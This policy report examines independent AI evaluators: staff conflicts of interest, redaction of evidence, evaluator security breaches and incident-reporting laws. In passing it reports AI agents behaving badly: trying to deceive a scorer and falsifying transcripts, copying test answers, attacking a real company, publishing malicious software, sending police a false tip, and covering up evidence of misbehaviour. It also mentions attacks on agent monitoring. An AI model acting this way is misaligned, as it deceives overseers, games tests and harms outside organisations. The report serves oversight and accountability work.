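| Friendships | Milder | Stepping aside if the friend is involved |
| Hope of a future job | Usually milder, but sometimes more rigorous | No job talks during the work |

Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to measure. If a former employee holds $2 million of shares and a report could lower the company's value by 1%, publishing it could cost them $20,000. With $20 million of shares and a 5% fall, the cost would be $1 million. The incentive can reverse when the evaluator is testing a competitor, since someone who owns shares in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Pledging the shares to charity weakens the personal motive, but the holder may still want the charity to get as much as possible.

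A former employee's legal agreements with a lab can distort a report without changing anyone's opinion. A confidentiality agreement may stop the former employee from telling colleagues a fact that would change the colleagues' conclusion. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based on public information. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign one. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released most former employees from the terms. Under an agreement like that, a critical report could cost its author money even if the company's value didn't change.

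Loyalty and grievance are harder to detect. An engineer who helped build a lab's monitoring has a reason not to conclude that it was useless. Someone who resigned over safety may be too quick to read an ambiguous transcript as proof that they were right to leave. Readers would need to know what the person worked on, which a job title rarely reveals.

Former lab employees' friendships with colleagues can outlast the job by many years. Journalists who cover AI also have such ties. The AI news outlet Transformer bars reporters from directly covering a company that employs their spouse, but it does not disclose friendships, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. That policy is practical for reporters, but evaluators who investigate a single company have fewer relationships to consider, so they can more easily disclose close friendships.

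### What former staff know

Former employees may know which records exist, who keeps them and how long the company stores them. This knowledge matters most when the company controls the search, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. Someone who had worked with OpenAI's systems might have asked on the first day for every run that contacted the message board, rather than for runs connected with the attack.

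Former lab staff may also recognise an evasive answer. If a company says it can't reconstruct the time of each action, an outsider has little basis for disputing this. A former engineer might know of a billing record that contains the times, or might confirm that the company is right.

Former employees' knowledge of a lab goes out of date as the lab replaces its systems, so they may wrongly assume that a safeguard still works as it did two years ago. Some of what they know is also confidential, so an evaluator should ask the developer to release them from their confidentiality duties for the investigation. Anthropic agreed to something similar for its current employees when it let them share confidential information with METR. If the developer refuses, a former employee may know what to ask for but be unable to explain why.

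### Evidence from other professions

Researchers have studied the revolving door in other professions for decades. Most of the best-known research is about people who leave a watchdog to work for the organisations it oversees, so it is more relevant to evaluator staff who are discussing jobs with labs than to those who used to work at one.

Auditing has the best-known rule on staff moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 206 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if, in the year before the audit began, one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked for the firm and helped audit the company. The former auditor may take the new job immediately, but the accounting firm then has to give up the audit. The rule guards against the risk that the remaining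 auditors will defer to a former colleague, or that the colleague will know how to get around their checks.

Studies of auditors who joined clients before the Act have had mixed results. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger abnormal accruals at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director than at companies that did not. Abnormal accruals are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain, and they can be a sign of manipulated profits. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no sign of greater manipulation at companies that hired finance executives directly from their auditor.

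Neither study randomly assigned former auditors to companies. Companies with complicated accounts may be more likely both to hire a former auditor and to need large adjustments, which would produce a link even if the hiring did no harm. Both studies also used data from before the Act, so they don't show whether a one-year gap helps.

The evidence on credit ratings is stronger. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts at rating agencies who later took jobs at firms they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same firms at the same time, and looked at how the gap changed before the analyst left. Analysts became more generous to their future employers, on average by a fraction of one step on the rating scale, but not to the other firms they rated.

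This design rules out two innocent explanations. If the firm's finances had improved, the other agency should have raised its rating too. If the analyst had become more lenient in general, the other firms they rated should also have benefited. But the study can't show what the analysts were thinking. Some may have favored a firm to get a job there. Others may have sincerely come to admire a firm and then applied to work there, but either way, readers would see a rating that was too favorable.

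Evidence from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on financial markets, points in the other direction. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough each outcome was, for example by whether the SEC named the company's chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively, but the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, DC.

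Lawyers may have worked harder to impress future employers. Or the best lawyers may have both won more and received better offers, in which case the prospect of a job may not have changed anyone's behaviour. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but it is evidence against the assumption that people who leave for industry must have treated it leniently.

The two results may differ because of who was hiring. The rating analysts joined firms they had rated, which benefited directly from generous ratings. The lawyers mostly joined law firms, which were not accused of anything and want people who are good at fighting cases. An evaluator who hopes to join the lab under investigation is closer to the analyst's position. The comparison is imperfect because a lab hiring safety researchers might prefer someone who has shown a talent for finding its faults. But readers can't tell which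 kind of employer the lab is, so an evaluator who is discussing a job with the lab should step aside.

The ratings study would be hard to repeat for AI incidents because it depended on two agencies regularly scoring the same firms on comparable scales. Usually only one evaluator investigates an AI incident, and that evaluator reports in prose.

### A disclosure that readers could use

Most of the published rules, including the minimum terms for independence in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, concern organisations rather than their staff. Apollo Research's bar on staff with a financial interest is an exception, but its published norms do not mention past jobs.

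METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, contains a good test. Staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". But METR has to guess how that outsider would react. If it published a short version of the details with each report, outsiders could judge for themselves.

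The form below would be enough for most cases. The answers describe an invented engineer who is helping to investigate a former employer.

| Item | What to state | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role and dates | Jobs and consulting for the developer or a competitor in the past four years, and any work on the systems under review | Engineer, March 2023 to October 2025; worked on logging software |
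| Equity | Shares and options held, in broad bands; when the person sold any; whether the company can cancel them or block a sale | Sold everything in January 2026 |
| Legal duties | Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms still in force, and any release for this report | Confidentiality duty, which the developer has waived for this investigation |
| Recusals | Parts of the work from which the person stepped aside | Did not assess the logging software |
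| Job talks | Any discussion of a job with the developer or a competitor, from a year before the work began until publication | None |

A reader could see from these answers that the engineer has no money at stake and is free to speak, and that someone else judged the engineer's old work. The label "former employee of the developer" would have left all of this out and might have caused more suspicion.

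The four-year period comes from the journal *PNAS*, which, as Bak-Coleman notes, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. A long period does little harm, because disclosing a past job doesn't bar anyone from working on a report. The post that Bak-Coleman cites for Cunningham's move dates from September 2025, eight months before METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*. The *PNAS* rule would cover the job, but a one-year rule might not, depending on the exact dates when Cunningham left and when work on the report began.

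The disclosure form should include ties to the lab's competitors, because a person with such ties can benefit from the lab's bad results. A rule Bak-Coleman cites for people who write American heart-disease guidelines similarly counts ties to a company whose product competes with one the guideline covers.

Readers need to know which findings the person worked on and when the talks began, but the form doesn't need to name the person. Bak-Coleman's description of METR's disclosure refers only to "one evaluator". A name would add little, and it could embarrass someone whose current employer knows about the talks but whose colleagues don't.

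An evaluator should also update a report if one of its authors joins the developer within a year of publication. US credit rating agencies have had a comparable duty since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If an analyst joins a company they helped rate in the previous year, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. An AI evaluator could do a similar check by having a colleague reread the transcripts behind the departing author's main findings.

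Filling in such a form does not mean admitting bias. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, a conflict does not imply wrongdoing, and the university can often manage it so that the research continues. Evaluators are more likely to answer fully if critics also accept that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing.

### Are cooling-off periods practicable?

It is practical to impose a cooling-off period on individual staff, but not to disqualify the whole organisation. METR's website lists 25 technical staff in addition to its leadership. Suppose five of them had joined in the past year, two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. If each had to stay out of investigations of their former employer for a year, no investigation would lose more than two people, or 8% of the technical staff. If hiring them disqualified all of METR, it could not investigate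 any of the three companies.

Most existing rules for people who arrive from industry take the individual approach. Under the SEC's independence rules, an accounting firm may hire a client's former employee, but that person may not take part in or influence the audit of any period when they worked for the client. A similar rule would let someone who left OpenAI in December 2025 examine what the agents did in the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, but not the training decisions OpenAI made before December.

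US federal employees normally have to stay out of specific cases involving a former employer for one year after leaving it. Their agency can make an exception if its need for the employee's help outweighs doubts about impartiality. These rules cover staff at CAISI, and private evaluators could adopt them too, provided they published each exception and the reason for it.

The 8% in the METR example understates the loss if those two people are the only ones who understand the company's systems. Evaluators could keep that expertise by letting former lab staff advise but not judge the evidence. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion of the heart-disease guidelines but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A former lab engineer could likewise explain how the logs work and suggest what to request, while colleagues decide what the evidence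 shows and write the findings.

Evaluators can also recruit from outside the labs. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes and making some of its contractors permanent. These recruits may not know a lab from the inside, but they can do much of the work, such as reading transcripts and checking counts. The pool is still small. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation while at Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff list.

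Restricting moves from evaluators to labs is harder. A researcher who had to wait a year before joining any lab might decide never to work for an evaluator, particularly one that pays less. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking a new job. A rule modelled on section 206 would avoid that problem by restricting the evaluator instead of the employee, but METR could then lose access to Anthropic for a year if one senior employee left to work there.

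For an investigation lasting a few weeks, an evaluator can ask its staff not to discuss jobs with the developer until the report is out, and the developer can promise not to approach them. Staff embedded at a developer may stay there indefinitely, so the same arrangement could become a permanent ban. They would do better to report any job talks as soon as the talks begin, hand their current findings to a colleague and let the evaluator check their recent work after they leave.

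## How much can be published safely, and who can check the rest?

Evaluators can safely publish most of what readers need to check an incident report, because few of those facts would help an attacker or a competitor. Evidence about how a developer trains its models is harder to release. Even if an evaluator has no ties to the developer, outsiders can't check what it concludes from that evidence unless someone else has seen the evidence too.

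### What each reason for secrecy covers

Developers and evaluators have five main reasons for withholding evidence, and none of them covers a whole report.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it seldom covers |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Working attack code, passwords, unfixed flaws, ways around monitoring | Whether internet access was on, which filters were off, how many runs took place |
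| Privacy of the organisations hit | Names, customer data, details that would identify them | Dates, the kind of damage, whether the organisation noticed |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, computing budgets, designs of unreleased models | What the prompt said about scope, sandbox settings, the evaluator's terms |
| Leaks into training data | Answers and complete solutions to test tasks | Scores, network rules, discarded runs |
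| Legal exposure | Lawyers' advice, material under a court order | When staff received a warning and what they did about it |

The risk of helping attackers is greatest before a flaw is fixed. After that, the risk comes mostly from revealing methods that would work elsewhere. In 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and METR reported that they found several new weaknesses. Readers can learn that monitoring failed without learning how to defeat it. Disclosing that a sandbox had internet access could help an attacker only while the connection was open, so the evaluator can publish that fact as soon as it closes the connection.

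The organisations that agents broke into have a good claim to privacy, but they can agree to publication. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected by its four incidents and could have asked them which details they would agree to have published.

Outsiders find claims of trade secrecy the hardest to test, because they don't know what a developer's competitors already have. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't share. A developer can often publish a ratio instead, such as one training run using twice as much computing power as another. Other details wouldn't help a competitor, for instance that a model's prompt wrongly said it had no internet access.

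Developers train models on text from the web, so a test's published solution can leak into training and let a model pass without having the skill. Kimi K3 left a trace in the network log because it copied its answers during the test, but a model that had learned them in training would not. Evaluators can avoid such leaks by publishing full transcripts only after they retire a task.

Legal exposure deserves the least weight of the five. A company that publishes what its staff knew may give evidence to the people it harmed, but keeping those facts secret would only protect the company from their consequences, not prevent anyone from misusing them. A small evaluator has a better excuse for secrecy if its contract with a developer forbids disclosure.

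### A conclusion with most of its evidence removed

METR's heavily redacted assessment of November 2026, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, is a difficult case for readers.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

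The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

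METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI would account for 80% of that increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

According to METR, Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help competitors. This is plausible for much of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training measurements, the computing power spent on each area and forecasts of a future model's results. A competitor could use such figures to decide where to spend its own money. Withholding them also serves more than Anthropic's own interests, since faster rivals could make AI development harder to control.

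The same reason is much less convincing for withholding a sentence about Anthropic's overall speed. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research considerably faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. Publishing that caveat would not have helped anyone build a better model, but at the time only readers of the private version saw it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

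The wording affected a safety judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

How much readers should rely on METR's assessment depends on the conclusion. The public evidence supports the doubling fairly well on its own. METR's overall range, 1.3 to 3, is wider than the benchmark's confidence interval, so the redacted evidence did not make METR more certain than the published trend would. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which suggests that the evidence is mixed.

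Readers have to take much more on trust about the future. By Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A reader can estimate how much METR's word should count with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often METR would reach this conclusion if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader gives the conclusion even odds based on the public evidence. With a ratio of three, METR's report raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If the reader suspects that METR absorbed its hosts' views and sets the ratio at 1.5, the probability rises only to 60%. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which favours a higher ratio because the team is less likely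 to have just found what it was looking for.

Brinsa reports that most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared the central judgement. METR could also publish each person's estimate, made before any group discussion, without revealing any secrets. This would show readers how far informed people disagreed about the same evidence.

### The transcript Anthropic promised

On 30 July Anthropic promised that within a week it would release one lightly redacted transcript from the run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. It said it would work to make others available but could not release them yet because it had to protect the organisations affected.

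Anthropic released the transcript and announced it in the September assessment, with links to a PDF and a copy on GitHub. If this was the first release, it was about five weeks late. In the assessment's introduction and summary, Anthropic does not mention releasing any of the other six runs.

Anthropic published the transcript of the run that worries it most, which counts in its favour and lets outsiders check its analysis. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in three cases, or 1% of all actions. But its timeline of the run extends to action 1,881, and three is only 0.16% of that. The percentage probably refers to a smaller set of about 270 actions. Anyone with the transcript can recount these cases, whereas readers of METR's report on OpenAI have only selected passages.

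Privacy is a good reason for withholding parts of the other runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and changing the name might not disguise the company. But the main question about these runs is why the model treated the attack as allowed. Anthropic could publish the model's reasoning on that point and leave out the company's systems and data. If Irregular agreed to retire the challenge, Anthropic could also publish the opening of each run, before the agent reached anything real.

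### Should the evidence be public?

In a September 2026 essay, Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but would no longer have to trust its judgement on difficult questions.

Cotra expects publication to help developers as well as the public. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn mainly from each other's publications, which seldom contain enough detail to copy a safety measure. Publication would also bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain than company staff from rapid progress. It would also expose incompetent or overly friendly evaluators, because others could see how they reached their conclusions.

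The best argument against publishing everything is that developers would show evaluators less if they expected it all to become public. Anthropic probably would not have shared forecasts for a future model with METR if they were going to be published. The public might then be able to check an evaluator's conclusion, but the evaluator would have seen very little. This argument is valid only for evidence that a developer has good reason to protect. It doesn't justify withholding the sandbox settings or the number of runs.

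Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make full publication impossible, and acknowledges that METR did not publish its prompts or code for the Hugging Face investigation. Cotra is too generous in thinking that a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as its authors can, because Cotra had access to the transcripts, while readers have only thirty quotations and METR's paraphrases. The missing prompts matter too, because METR used them to instruct its analysis agents on what to count as deception or concern for humans. METR could probably release most of these prompts more easily than OpenAI could release the transcripts.

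Brookings, a US think tank, raises a different worry in the title of its 2026 article on how to make evaluators' new access to AI companies useful, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An evaluator can spend weeks inside a company and still give outsiders no way to test its conclusions. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic produced a good deal of evidence for METR but much less for everyone else. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

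Giving an evaluator access can uncover problems before the evaluator publishes anything, as happened with Anthropic's fourth incident. METR could compare the public and private versions of the August report only because it had both. Access is therefore valuable even when it leaves the public with little evidence. But an evaluator that wants credit for its access should state which tests it ran and which results went against the developer.

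### Evaluators can be hacked too

Developers have some reason to worry about how evaluators handle their secrets. METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year as near-misses in its security update of 31 August.

In March an attacker stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account. A researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in an AI-written application switched off its login check. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, 50% more than METR used in its investigation at OpenAI. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so many tokens, the credits were free, and the key had no spending limit.

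In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database. It was supposed to contain only unpublished results from public models, but it also held some output that METR classes as sensitive, a category it uses for private models and hidden reasoning. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

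METR's written precautions would not have prevented the March theft. In February, METR (2026) had described strict controls, including limits on which devices could log in to most services and which transcripts each researcher could read. The researcher's personal server was outside those controls, though the researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR has since hired a security lead, tightened its rules on using outside machines and separated its public applications from its internal systems. It also showed the update to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes, so companies with an interest in METR's security had some influence on the account.

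Information kept inside the developer is not completely safe either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. A developer should therefore compare the risk of sharing with its own security record, not with perfect secrecy, although this incident doesn't show that evaluators are as secure as developers.

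The number of copies matters as well. If each organisation that holds a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n holders is:

1 − 0.98^n

With five holders, the risk is almost 10%. A developer can reduce it by letting evaluators read sensitive records on its own systems instead of giving each evaluator a copy.

After its incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices. This is reasonable, provided the requirements are public and apply equally to all evaluators. Otherwise a developer could use them to exclude an evaluator that criticises it.

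### Between publication and secrecy

An evaluator that has read both the full and public versions of a document can at least judge whether the redactions are justified. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed both Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and the redactions for the public version. By contrast, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Evaluators should make this assessment routinely, because nobody else is in a position to do so.

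A second evaluator could go further by repeating the analysis. For the November assessment, another team could study the redacted evidence and record its own estimate before seeing METR's. Even if the teams could publish only their estimates and methods, agreement would be more convincing than one team's estimate alone. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with Hugging Face, so METR need not be the only organisation with access.

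The second team could work in a secure room. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes precautions that other industries use, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file a visitor opens. The paper divides an evaluator's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It defines three overall levels, from querying a model with minimal information to examining its inner workings with comprehensive information.

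These levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, and an incident investigation may not fit any of them. At OpenAI, METR had access to the agents' raw reasoning but could not query the main model, and it had only six days on site. An investigator should therefore describe each part of its access separately.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies seven security risks of giving outsiders access, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. It rates these risks for six kinds of access and assigns precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. METR had security incidents in 2026 that fit two of these categories, stolen credentials in March and accidental exposure in May.

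This approach is useful because it makes a developer specify the danger. An investigator who reads old transcripts in a secure room has no way to steal a model, so the developer can't cite theft as a reason to refuse access. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project, but the framework would also help an evaluator challenge a vague refusal.

A secure enclave could sometimes replace the room. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs an agreed analysis on secret data and releases only the result. A second evaluator could use one to recount the runs that went online without seeing any commands. Charnock and colleagues caution that all parties currently have to be online at the same time and that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations. An enclave would also be of little help in judging an agent's motive, because somebody has to read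 the agent's reasoning to do that.

Regulators and legislators could also read unredacted reports. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full November assessment. Officials answer to the public and don't depend on a developer's invitation, but they may have to keep what they read secret and may lack the expertise to interpret it. They would be most useful if they could publish a short statement on whether the redacted evidence supports the public conclusion.

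These arrangements assume that the records still exist and that nobody has changed them. A developer could store encrypted logs with an outside archive and give the key to a different organisation, so that neither could read them alone. The agreement would specify who may open the logs and when, for example after an incident that affects outsiders. This would prevent a developer from deleting inconvenient records, but storing very large collections would be expensive, and the archive would become a target for hackers.

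Publishing a hash, the short code that changes if anybody alters a file, costs much less. On the day of a run, the developer would calculate and publish:

c = H(r ‖ d)

Here d is the record, r is a long random number that the developer stores with it, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. If the developer later releases d and r, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it equals c. Without r, an outsider could guess a short record. For example, if a field can only be "internet on" or "internet off", the outsider could hash both and see which one matches c.

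One published code can cover many runs. The developer hashes the runs' codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code is left. To prove later that a particular run was included, it would need to release only seven of the other codes for AISI's 122 runs, or 29 for the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. If the developer hashes each field separately, it can also reveal whether a run had internet access while keeping the commands secret.

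Hashes can't show that a record was accurate or that the developer included every run. Publishing the number of runs with the hashes would make omissions easier to detect, because an investigator could compare that number with the request logs. The agents must also have no access to the system that creates the hashes. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

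METR and Anthropic could use the same method for the November assessment. METR would publish a hash of the unredacted report now, and they would agree on dates for reconsidering each redaction. Details that could help a competitor today may be obsolete in two years, or sooner if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. Once Anthropic released the full text, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had revised it and judge whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions.

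## Who can compel disclosure after an incident?

In the European Union, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and access to its models. In the United States, courts and congressional committees can demand records, but only once a lawsuit or an inquiry is under way. None of the main AI rules in force in December 2026 requires a developer to let outsiders investigate an incident or an evaluator to report a failure of its own test.

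### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines and a list of what reports should include. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until 1 January 2027. The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to developers' top models before release.

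| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers | Nobody has to |
| What? | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents | Developers may offer models for testing |
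| To whom? | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The federal government |
| How fast? | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | Up to 30 days before release |
| What do outsiders see? | Reports are confidential | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly report by the office | Few details of the framework |
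| Must an evaluator report its own incident? | No | No | No | No |

Signers of the EU Code have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Their reports should cover the chain of events and the root cause. California requires only the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and a note on whether it involved internal use of the model.

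Signers of the Code must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. This duty concerns what a model might do, so it gives nobody a right to investigate an incident. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

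The Act gives the Commission stronger powers than the Code does. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts to examine a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These experts would not need the developer's goodwill. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that much of the incident falls outside the Act.

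SB 53 covers far fewer events. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

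Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the last category is likely to apply. The agents tried to deceive a scorer and falsified parts of some transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether this behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI had an interest in deciding that it did not. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, which Anthropic attributes to recklessness, would probably not count. The law does not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they are.

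The deadlines also depend on how hard a developer looks for incidents, because the reporting period starts when it learns of one. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even a 72-hour reporting period would not have started until two months after the event.

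Short deadlines do little to speed up the explanation of an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within two days of discovering it, soon enough to meet any of these deadlines, but METR's findings came five weeks later.

A regulator can still learn of an evaluator's incident through the developer, whose reporting duties cover its model even when an evaluator is testing it. If Mythos 5 had caused serious enough harm in AISI's test, Anthropic would have had to report it. California's office also accepts reports from the public, so an evaluator could send one voluntarily. AISI is part of a government department, so British freedom of information law applies to it, but the law has exemptions for security and commercial secrets. Irregular and Frontier Security are private companies and have no equivalent duty.

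### What companies promised in the autumn

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment calls for "robust internal controls", independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball describes its requirements for outside assessment as broad. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

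Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed the first deadlines on 3 December. The signers are to hire external auditors by the end of December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the deadline for settling the standards those auditors should apply.

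Professional auditors noticed the weakness early. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the audit firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Another auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that without rules, careful auditors will lose work to careless ones. Both auditors' firms could profit from stricter rules, but their argument is still sound, and the Gujarat trial showed the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers this kind of self-regulation largely a step forward but says other questions remain open.

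Hoefer reports that in October the White House task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Within days, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance that asks operators to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before they restart a system. The guidance also covers near-misses and events that affect nobody outside the developer.

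This definition fits the events of 2026 much better than SB 53's does. Between May and August, for example, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website after a practice version failed to load. That looks like an incident under the federal guidance but falls far short of one under California law. The guidance also refers to whoever operates the agent, so it fits an evaluator running its own test, but following it is voluntary.

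In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, proposes legislation that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside frontier developers. This would make it harder for a developer to remove an evaluator that criticised it, though how much harder would depend on who appoints the evaluators and who controls their reports.

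### What Congress and the courts can obtain

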